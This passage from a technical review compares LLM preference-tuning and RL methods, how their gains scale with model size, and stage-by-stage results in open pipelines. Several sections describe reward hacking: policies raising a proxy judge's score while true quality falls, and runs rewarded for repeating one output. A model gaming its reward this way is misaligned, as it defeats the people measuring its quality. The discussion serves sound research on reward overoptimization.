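### Pairwise and pointwise losses

On Llama 3.1 8B, the eight methods formed two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, while APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT scored between 20.8% and 23.2%.

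The four better losses are pairwise, which means that they depend only on the difference between the winning answer's score and the losing answer's score. DPO tries to make this difference large, for example, while IPO pushes it toward a fixed target. The other four are pointwise, so they raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two scores, a simple loss of each kind is

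$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

If the winner's score is 3 and the loser's is 2, the pairwise loss is 0.31 and the pointwise loss is 2.18. Subtracting 2.5 from both scores leaves the pairwise loss at 0.31 but cuts the pointwise loss to 0.95, even though the gap between the scores is the same. Pointwise training therefore pushes a model to remove any offset shared by a prompt's two answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity the model needs for telling good answers from bad ones.

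They tested the idea on very small neural networks, with 1,000 runs for each setup. All the losses were equally accurate when the training data contained no shared offsets. With shared offsets, the pairwise losses did better in networks of intermediate size, but all the losses performed similarly in the smallest and largest networks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues see the same pattern in language models, where the methods' scores separated only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. For the 3B model, chat was hard and summarization was easy, and the two groups of losses scored about the same on both. The gap between the groups was clear for the 8B model on chat. On math, it was small for Qwen2.5-7B and grew to about 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B. But the researchers had no independent measure of difficulty, so these results illustrate the explanation more than they test it. In a summary for general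 readers, they extend the main finding to all the models they tried but describe it as a tendency.

The division into pairwise and pointwise methods is fairly well supported for the 8B model. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, it gave the largest gap on all four chat measures. For the 3B model, it did so on only two.

The researchers also used the same score in both kinds of loss, which is a cleaner test. On Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaPO's score reached 31.6% accuracy in a pairwise loss and 29.2% in a pointwise one, while the score from a DPO variant reached 28.4% and 27.5%. The pairwise loss was more accurate both times, but the DPO variant's score did so much worse that even its pairwise version was 4.4 points below DPO. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses, although Gorbatovski and colleagues describe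 the score as secondary.

### Twenty losses at fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The models trained on problems from GSM8K. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, with the gain in brackets.

| Model size | Start | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
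| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 (+14.4) | 34.0 (+14.4) | 26.1 (+6.5) |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 (+23.2) | 49.1 (+17.9) | 38.7 (+7.5) |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 (+7.7) | 14.4 (+3.8) | 6.9 (−3.8) |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 (+0.6) | 83.9 (+8.0) | 85.8 (+10.0) |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B, where SFT added almost nothing. Li concludes that model size reversed the ranking. Another possible conclusion from the 7B results is that SFT stops helping once the starting model is strong. Several details of the experiment make both conclusions uncertain.

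SFT trained the models on the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs drawn from the models' own attempts. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from the reference solutions.

The scoring rule also had a large effect. The table uses a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the expected format. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% under a more flexible one that could extract answers from other formats. SFT raised accuracy by about seven points under the strict rule but lowered it by nearly 19 points, to 44.3%, under the flexible one. Accuracy under the flexible rule also fell below the starting model's after DPO (42.9%) and SimPO (40.6%).

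Under the flexible rule at 7B, DPO ranks first of five methods with 85.0% and SimPO ranks fourth with 81.0%. Li acknowledges that formatting explains much of SimPO's rise but gives no flexible score for the 7B starting model, so it is unclear how much each method improved the model's ability to solve problems.

Li trained the 7B models with LoRA but updated all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. To check whether this mattered, Li repeated three of the 3B runs with LoRA, and the results barely changed. However, the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO exactly match those of the original full-training runs, at 238 and 91 correct answers, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two training procedures differed. Training took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, a far larger gap than the difference in size would suggest, so the 7B runs may have differed in some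 other way too.

Few of the results come from genuine repeats. Li found that a software bug had given the models the same data order whatever the random seed. After fixing it, Li repeated the main preference and SFT runs at 1.5B and some at 3B, but not those at 7B. SimPO's score at 1.5B fell from 43.4% in the original run to an average of 38.7% over three seeds. Its two-point lead over DPO at 7B comes from effectively one run of each method.

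Li's largest experiment compared DPO with 19 other preference losses at 1.5B parameters, using five runs for each. None of them significantly beat DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. FocalPO, which had beaten DPO on chat benchmarks in its own paper, scored 2.7 points lower than DPO.

From this, Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by only about one point. The results don't rule out larger effects. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but DPO's own runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and Li used a strict significance threshold to account for testing 19 losses. A loss with results as variable as DPO's would have needed a lead of about six points to reach significance. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was also identical in all five runs, so those runs may not have been fully independent.

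Using the same settings for every method does not tune them equally, as SimPO's results show. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. SimPO's loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so the target difference between the winning and losing answers is $\gamma/\beta = 5$. To reach it, tokens in the winning answer must be, on average, about 150 times as probable as tokens in the losing one. At the ratio of 0.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, they need to be only about 1.6 times as probable. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on math, though larger ones, and found that SimPO did best at $\beta = 20$, which is 200 times the value Li used. SimPO's poor results in Li's smaller models are therefore weak evidence against the method.

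Training on a single task also limits the results. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. On three general reasoning tests, every method's average score was within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Much of the difference on GSM8K may therefore come from how well the models learned its answer format.

### Reinforcement learning and preference losses together

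In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, including many reinforcement-learning methods, in more than 3,500 runs. They tried most algorithms with 27 combinations of settings, made up of three learning rates, three strengths of the KL penalty and three values of an algorithm-specific parameter. They chose these parameters after talking to the methods' inventors.

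For each task, every algorithm started from the same two-billion-parameter Gemma model, already trained on that task. A larger Gemma model then compared each resulting model's responses with the starting model's on 200 prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no gain.

| Algorithm | Summarization | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
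| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline (a simple policy-gradient method) did well on both tasks. IPO tied with DPO on summarization but barely beat the starting model on the other task. Spangher and colleagues still list IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms.

Small differences in these win rates mean little. With 200 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the researchers estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons, and one that was better on 75% of prompts would win 60%. The true differences between algorithms could therefore be larger than those in the table. GRPO's win rate of 75% is above the 70% maximum, so luck or a systematic bias in the judge may have raised it.

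Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so an even lower rate might have changed the rankings. Because the study used only one small starting model per task, it also can't show how the rankings depend on the starting model.

### How stable the rankings are

DPO and IPO appear in all three studies, and SimPO in two. The table shows IPO's and SimPO's leads over DPO in points, with negative numbers where DPO did better.

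| Study | Model and test | IPO minus DPO | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, math | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B, math | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Li | Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct, GSM8K | +3.2 | −10.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, GSM8K, strict | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, GSM8K, flexible | −1.9 | −4.0 |
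| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, summarization | 0 | not tested |
| | Gemma 2B, helpfulness and harmlessness | −18 | not tested |

When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for good settings, IPO and SimPO scored within 1.4 points of DPO in all of these tests. Li's study did not include such a search, and SimPO's scores ranged from 10.4 points below DPO's to 2.0 points above. Poor settings may therefore explain much of the apparent instability that Li attributes to model size, although the two studies also used different tasks.

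IPO's 18-point deficit is harder to explain, because Spangher and colleagues did tune its settings. They chose each algorithm's best run partly by its reward, and warn that some models earned high rewards while repeatedly producing the same output. Something similar may have happened to IPO.

The studies also differ on how much reinforcement learning adds. In Li's experiment at 1.5B, the reinforcement-learning method SGRPO scored 58.0%, almost nine points more than DPO. In Spangher and colleagues' study, DPO roughly matched the best reinforcement-learning methods on one task and was within six points on the other. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, whereas Li's used a fixed set of preference pairs. SGRPO's advantage may therefore come at least partly from training on fresh answers, which DPO can also do.

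The methods in each study start from the same models, so none of them gains an advantage from a weaker starting model. But the starting model can still affect which differences a researcher sees. Pairwise losses beat pointwise losses by an average of 5.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.5 on Llama 3.2 3B. A team that tested only the 3B model could reasonably have concluded that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses hardly matters.

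## Studies that varied model size

Most academic comparisons of alignment methods use models with fewer than ten billion weights, while commercial developers often train much larger ones. If larger models gain less from the same training signal, gains measured on small models overstate what a method would add to a large one. The equal-tuning studies don't settle whether they do, since DPO added less to Gorbatovski and colleagues' 3B model than to their 8B model, and gains in Li's experiments followed no steady trend with size. In studies that covered a wider range of sizes, the results seem to depend on where the reward comes from.

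### Larger policies with the same reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Gao and colleagues ran an early test of policy size in 2022, using an artificial setup that made true quality easy to measure. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with six billion weights, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized policies against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

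"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters after the same supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers. The larger policy started with a higher score from the gold reward model but gained less before its score peaked. The results were similar whether the proxy reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters.

The gold score has no fixed maximum, so a benchmark ceiling can't explain this. The larger policy also doesn't seem to have exploited the proxy's errors sooner. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

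$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit of optimizing against the proxy, and $\beta$ reflects the harm from the proxy's errors, which grows faster than the benefit as distance increases. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A policy that exploited the proxy sooner would peak at a smaller $d$, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was also similar.

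Under this formula, a smaller gain at the same distance means $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrank in the same proportion. That would happen if the larger policy's answers varied less in quality, because the gain at a given KL distance is proportional to the spread in quality. This is only one possible explanation, and two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested a wider range of model sizes, training GLM models with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32B reward model. The reward model had been trained on human preferences and on whether solutions to math and programming problems were correct. The average gain across MATH, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) fell steadily with model size, from 4.4 points for the 9B model to 1.9 for the 200B model.

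They also used a 200B reward model and report that gains shrank as policy size increased under different reward models, but they give figures only for the 32B one. The missing figures would show whether the smaller reward model limited the 200B policy's gain. It did if that policy gained clearly more from the 200B reward model, but if the gain was still only about two points, the cause must be something else.

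### Why the gain might shrink

Having less room to improve on the benchmarks probably doesn't fully explain why the larger models gained less. The 9B model averaged 32.3% on the three tests before reinforcement learning, so its 4.4-point gain is an increase of about 0.2 in log-odds. For its 1.9-point gain to be an equal increase in log-odds, the 200B model would have had to start near 88%. A 2024 model is very unlikely to have scored that high on tests this hard, although the required score would be lower if the tests mixed very easy and very hard questions.

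Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards. A judge that can tell a small model's good answers from its bad ones may be unable to do so for a model as capable as itself. Gao and colleagues' analysis of noisy rewards shows how this could reduce the gain. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt has standard deviation $s$ and the judge's errors have standard deviation $e$, with both normally distributed and independent. Only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of any rise in the judge's score is then a real improvement. Combining this with the earlier formula for the gain at a fixed KL distance gives

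$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The table applies the formula to an invented case where a large policy's answers vary half as much as a small policy's and $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ is set to 1.

| Judge's error $e$ | Small policy's gain ($s = 1$) | Large policy's gain ($s = 0.5$) | Large as share of small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 40% |
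| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

A better judge increases the gains of both policies, and proportionally more for the large one. But even with a perfect judge, the large policy gains half as much as the small one because its answers vary less in quality. A weak judge and a narrow spread in answer quality can therefore both contribute to the decline in gains as model size increases.

There is good evidence that the reward model's size affects the gain when the policy stays the same. In Hou and colleagues' experiments with the 9B policy, PPO with four answers per prompt gained 2.8 points on the three tests with a 9B reward model and 4.5 with a 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the gains were 3.9 and 4.8 points. However, the smaller reward model produced better results on AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark.

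*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7B policy with reward models ranging from 7B to 72B parameters. The largest reward model gave the best Arena-Hard results after adjusting for style. The 7B reward model tended to reward longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

A noisy judge might also only slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied this in a simplified model and in programming experiments with artificial errors. The errors mainly lengthened training unless the checker accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, in which case training made the model worse. A large policy with a poor judge might therefore catch up if it trained for longer. More training probably wouldn't have helped much in Hou and colleagues' setup, where the 9B policy's test scores soon leveled off while the judge's reward kept rising.

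Larger policies may also exploit the same judge's errors (reward hacking) sooner. The true score would then rise and then fall while the judge's score kept climbing. Alternatively, a larger policy may change less under the same training settings. Gao and colleagues' 6B policy moved a smaller KL distance than the 1.2B one in the same number of steps, so comparing models at a fixed step count can understate what a large model could gain.

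Training every policy size with every judge size, and with an exact checker where possible, would best separate these explanations. If weak judges are the main problem, the largest policies should benefit most from better judges. If the benchmark is nearly solved, a better judge should add little, but harder questions should restore the gain. If the policy is hacking the reward, stopping training earlier should recover the lost quality.

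### Two kinds of judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge, though not in every combination. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to write short stories, using online DPO with a judge model comparing each pair of stories. "Answer-Only" judges gave a verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. The gold evaluator was a separate 32B model trained on Reddit votes.

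With a 4B judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings under the Answer-Only judge. Under the Thinking judge, the 8B policy also reached the highest peak, but it peaked early and then declined. The table gives the Answer-Only judge's lead at the peak in Elo points, which are based on pairwise comparisons. A 302-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons.

| Policy size | Peak under the Thinking judge (of about 460 steps) | Answer-Only lead at peak (95% interval) |
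|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | near the end | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | about step 320 | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | about step 130 | 302 (158 to 573) |

The kind of judge made the most difference for the largest policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their data don't identify the cause. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy showed the expected pattern of reward hacking, as its rating from its own Thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Raychev and colleagues' suggestion may still be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that both policies peaked at the same KL distance, because the 8B policy may have covered that distance in fewer steps.

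Another possibility is that the stories didn't get worse. The gold evaluator was an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When a different, much larger Qwen3 model compared stories by 4B policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. High gold ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one Answer-Only run, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

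Making the judge larger than the policy still helped. For a 4B policy with Answer-Only judges, the average of the five best gold ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4B judge to 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict how well it would train a policy. The Thinking judges were more accurate than the Answer-Only judges at every size, yet they usually produced lower-rated policies.

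These results leave open whether larger policies gain less. The main comparisons use each policy's final rating rather than its improvement from its starting point, and each curve comes from a single run. The 8B policy also trained only with 4B judges, so the study can't show whether it would have gained more from a better judge than the 4B policy did.

### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR's automatic checks remove most of the problem of weak judges. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on about 50,000 math problems. The share of unseen problems that a model got wrong, $L$, fell with the number of training problems $D$ according to

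$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the model's size and $E(N)$ sets the starting level of the curve. In their fit for pretrained models, $K_{\max}$ is 0.163 and $N_0$ is 17 billion. Ten times as many training problems would then remove about 5% of a 3B model's errors, 22% of a 32B model's and 26% of a 72B model's. Larger models learned more from the same data, but the advantage leveled off beyond 32B.

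A second formula, fitted to the first 30% of training, estimates the most each pretrained model could gain.

| Size | Final score (%) | Estimated maximum gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| 7B | 33.8 | 18.8 |
| 14B | 45.0 | 25.2 |
| 32B | 54.0 | 32.8 |
| 72B | 60.7 | 30.8 |

If the models had achieved these maximum gains by the end of training, the 3B model would have gained about 0.6 in log-odds, the 32B model 1.5 and the 72B model 1.3. The floor of the scale therefore can't explain why the small models gained so little. A more likely reason is that they rarely solved a problem, so nearly all their answers earned the same reward of zero.

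This result is nearly the opposite of Hou and colleagues'. The difference in size range can't explain the contrast, because the estimated gain kept rising between 7B and 32B. An exact reward may explain it. But Tan and colleagues measured these gains on problems similar to the training data, and their models improved little at programming or science, which made up two of Hou and colleagues' three tests.

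Larger models also gained more in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026). The 7B model learned faster than the 1.5B and 3B models under all four reward designs, and the gaps in success rate widened during training.

The amount of training can also change which model appears to gain more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the gain after an amount of computing $C$ as

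$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the score the model would eventually approach, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that gives half the total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two models could each gain 30 points and $B = 2$, but one needs three times as much computing to get halfway. When the faster model has gained 15 points, the slower one has gained only 3.

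Khatri and colleagues found that Llama-4 Scout, a model with 16 expert networks, only some of which are active at a time, approached a much higher score than an 8B model did. It surpassed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scout probably also started with a higher score, so its higher final score doesn't establish that it gained more.

### Side effects of RLHF

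Two early Anthropic papers also found that alignment training worked better on larger models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that the benefits of modest interventions grew with model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then found that RLHF made small models worse on many language tests, a loss it called an "alignment tax." Models with 13 and 52 billion weights did better on these tests after RLHF when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it contained a few.

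These tests measured side effects on general abilities, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' result. A large model can gain less of the quality that the reward measures and still avoid losses in other abilities. The large models may also have improved mostly by better understanding what a question asks for, since the improvement disappeared when examples in the prompt supplied that information. And as Gao and colleagues point out, the 2022 experiments trained larger policies against larger reward models.

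### Size, pretraining and SFT

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, controlled for this by pretraining models with 1 and 4 billion weights on the same 50 billion tokens. The 4B model scored higher on MATH both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more than the 1B model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to the 1B model's pretraining increased its gain substantially.

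The 4B model may have been undertrained. Bansal and colleagues put 50 billion tokens at about 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount for the 1B model, which would make it only about 0.6 times the compute-optimal amount for the 4B model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining data had a stronger effect than model size on how fast models improved. With the same number of pretraining tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster. Gains that seem to grow with size may therefore partly reflect better pretraining.

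Most of these studies can't separate the effect of model size from that of SFT quality. Gao and colleagues gave both policies the same SFT data, but that doesn't guarantee equally good starting models. Tan and colleagues offer a better check because they trained both the pretrained and the Instruct versions of every Qwen2.5 size. Learning efficiency rose with size and then leveled off in both series, so differences in post-training are unlikely to have caused the trend.

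*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied the SFT within several model sizes. In a math experiment with a 7B model, the version with helpful SFT produced the target behavior 26.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, compared with 3.9% for the version without this extra SFT. With a dense reward, which gives frequent feedback, both ended above 85%, so the weaker start gained more. With a sparse reward, only the version with helpful SFT learned the behavior. A third version, with SFT that worked against the target behavior, failed to learn it under either reward.

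## Preference tuning in large open training pipelines

Most academic experiments on preference optimization start from a model trained on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations. Developers of large open models do far more SFT before this stage. If preference optimization worked only because the SFT was poor, it should add almost nothing to their models. Several of these developers publish scores after every training stage, and these scores are the best evidence that preference optimization can still improve a good starting model.

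### One set of answers, used in two ways

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released their training data, code and checkpoints. The 7B "Think" model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples, most written by two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The researchers then trained a development version of this SFT model in two runs, using a new set of answers by Qwen3-32B. In one run, they continued SFT on these answers. In the other, they used DPO, with each Qwen3-32B answer as the preferred response and an answer by the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one.

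| Test | SFT model | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
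| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered every score, while DPO raised seven of the ten. DPO's largest drop was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. But Qwen3-32B scored higher than the SFT model on all ten tests, averaging 83.2, so the SFT model got worse by imitating a much better model. The training settings may have contributed, since too high a learning rate can erase some of what a model learned earlier. DPO's gain of 2.6 points is therefore more informative than the 5.8-point loss from SFT.

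The researchers also ran reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps from both the final SFT model and the DPO model.

| Test | SFT | SFT, then RL | DPO | DPO, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 77.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 42.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 63.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
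| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Average | 70.1 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the weaker SFT model's average score by 1.8 points and the DPO model's by 1.4, which narrowed the DPO model's lead from 2.6 points to 2.2. The DPO model still finished higher on eight of the ten tests. If DPO had only repaired simple faults, reinforcement learning would probably have repaired them too and removed most of the lead. The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when both had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent. Each result after reinforcement learning comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two on individual tests aren't reliable.

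### The delta learning hypothesis

The Olmo 3 preference pairs follow *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes.

In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO that preferred two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The direction of the difference within each pair therefore mattered more than the number of headings in either answer.

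The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, another Allen Institute model, which solved 76.0% of GSM8K's school math problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 75.7%, and the 1B version solved 44.4%. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered Tülu's accuracy. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the preferred responses and the 1B model's as the rejected ones raised it to 81.5%, about 23% fewer errors than the starting model made.

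The 3B model solved only about four fewer of the 1,319 problems than Tülu, so it was barely the weaker model. A stricter test took the preferred answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 66.2% of the problems, and the rejected answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which solved 39.2%. Tülu still improved to 79.8%.

The average score of Tülu's SFT model over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to between 59.3 and 63.4, depending on which small models wrote the preference pairs. The best result was slightly above the 63.0 produced by Tülu's original preference data, which was made using much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge. Some of the gain may still come from good answers, since every model that wrote winning answers was better than Tülu on MATH, one of the tests on which Tülu improved most.

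Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that assigns inputs $x$ to one of two classes. The student gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, and two teachers supply a preferred label $y_c$ and a rejected label $y_r$. The gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y - \sigma(\theta \cdot x))\,x$. Subtracting the rejected label's gradient from the preferred label's gives

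$$(y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels out of the update, and inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the better and worse teachers' weights make with the correct weights. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. For normally distributed inputs, the average update's component in the direction of the correct weights is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, so the update helps whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad.

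The student's own errors complicate this. Its cosine improves at a rate proportional to

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers overlaps with the student's errors. With many dimensions, $n$ is usually close to zero. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ shrinks as the student gets better. Ignoring $n$, the same small step raises the accuracy of a student at 86% only about half as fast as that of a student at 70%. In this model, then, preference pairs can still help a good starting model, but they help it less.

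The language-model experiments are broadly consistent with that. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, gained only 0.4 points on average when DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Reversing the pairs lowered its average score by 0.7 points. The gain on Tülu's unfinished SFT model was much larger, though the pairs and the tests also differed.

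A large quality gap between paired answers isn't enough to improve a model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then stopped improving. Training on pairs of 72B answers with 32B or 14B answers made Tülu worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in those pairs, which may be especially harmful when both are much better than the model's own.

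Ettinger and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the "Instruct" version of Olmo 3, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. Upgrading the judge and the models that wrote the answers produced an average score of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 they got from older preference data. When they added answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. But training on pairs with less contrast between the answers had already improved on the SFT model's 51.9, so contrast accounts for only part of the gain.

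### Gains at each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT, DPO and RLVR to three sizes of Llama 3.1. Each cell below gives the scores after these three stages, in that order.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4, 33.5, 34.5 | 26.3, 49.6, 49.8 | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5, 42.0, 43.7 | 53.7, 62.3, 63.0 | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2, 84.3, 87.6 | 91.1, 93.5, 93.5 | 93.6, 94.2, 95.5 |
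| IFEval | 72.8, 81.1, 82.4 | 82.1, 82.6, 83.2 | 82.4, 85.0, 86.0 |
| Safety | 93.1, 87.2, 85.5 | 94.4, 89.0, 88.3 | 87.7, 85.5, 86.7 |
| Average of all reported tests | 60.6, 64.7, 65.1 | 72.6, 76.2, 76.2 | 77.5, 79.6, 80.7 |

DPO's average gain fell from 4.1 points at 8B to 3.6 at 70B and 2.1 at 405B, though the largest model's average leaves out two of the tests. On the ten tests available for all three sizes, AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, accounts for about half of DPO's total gain at 8B and nearly 90% at 405B. The average gain on the other nine tests was 2.0 points at 8B, 1.2 at 70B and 0.3 at 405B.

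RLVR's effect at 405B also looks larger than it was, because almost half of its 7.4-point gain on MATH recovered the 3.5 points lost during DPO.

Later reports give similar tables. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from a group of Swiss public institutions, which ran reinforcement learning before DPO. The next table compares the two kinds of training. The Olmo averages cover the 17 tests reported for all three Olmo models, and the other averages are the developers' own. Because the tests differ, only models from the same family are comparable.

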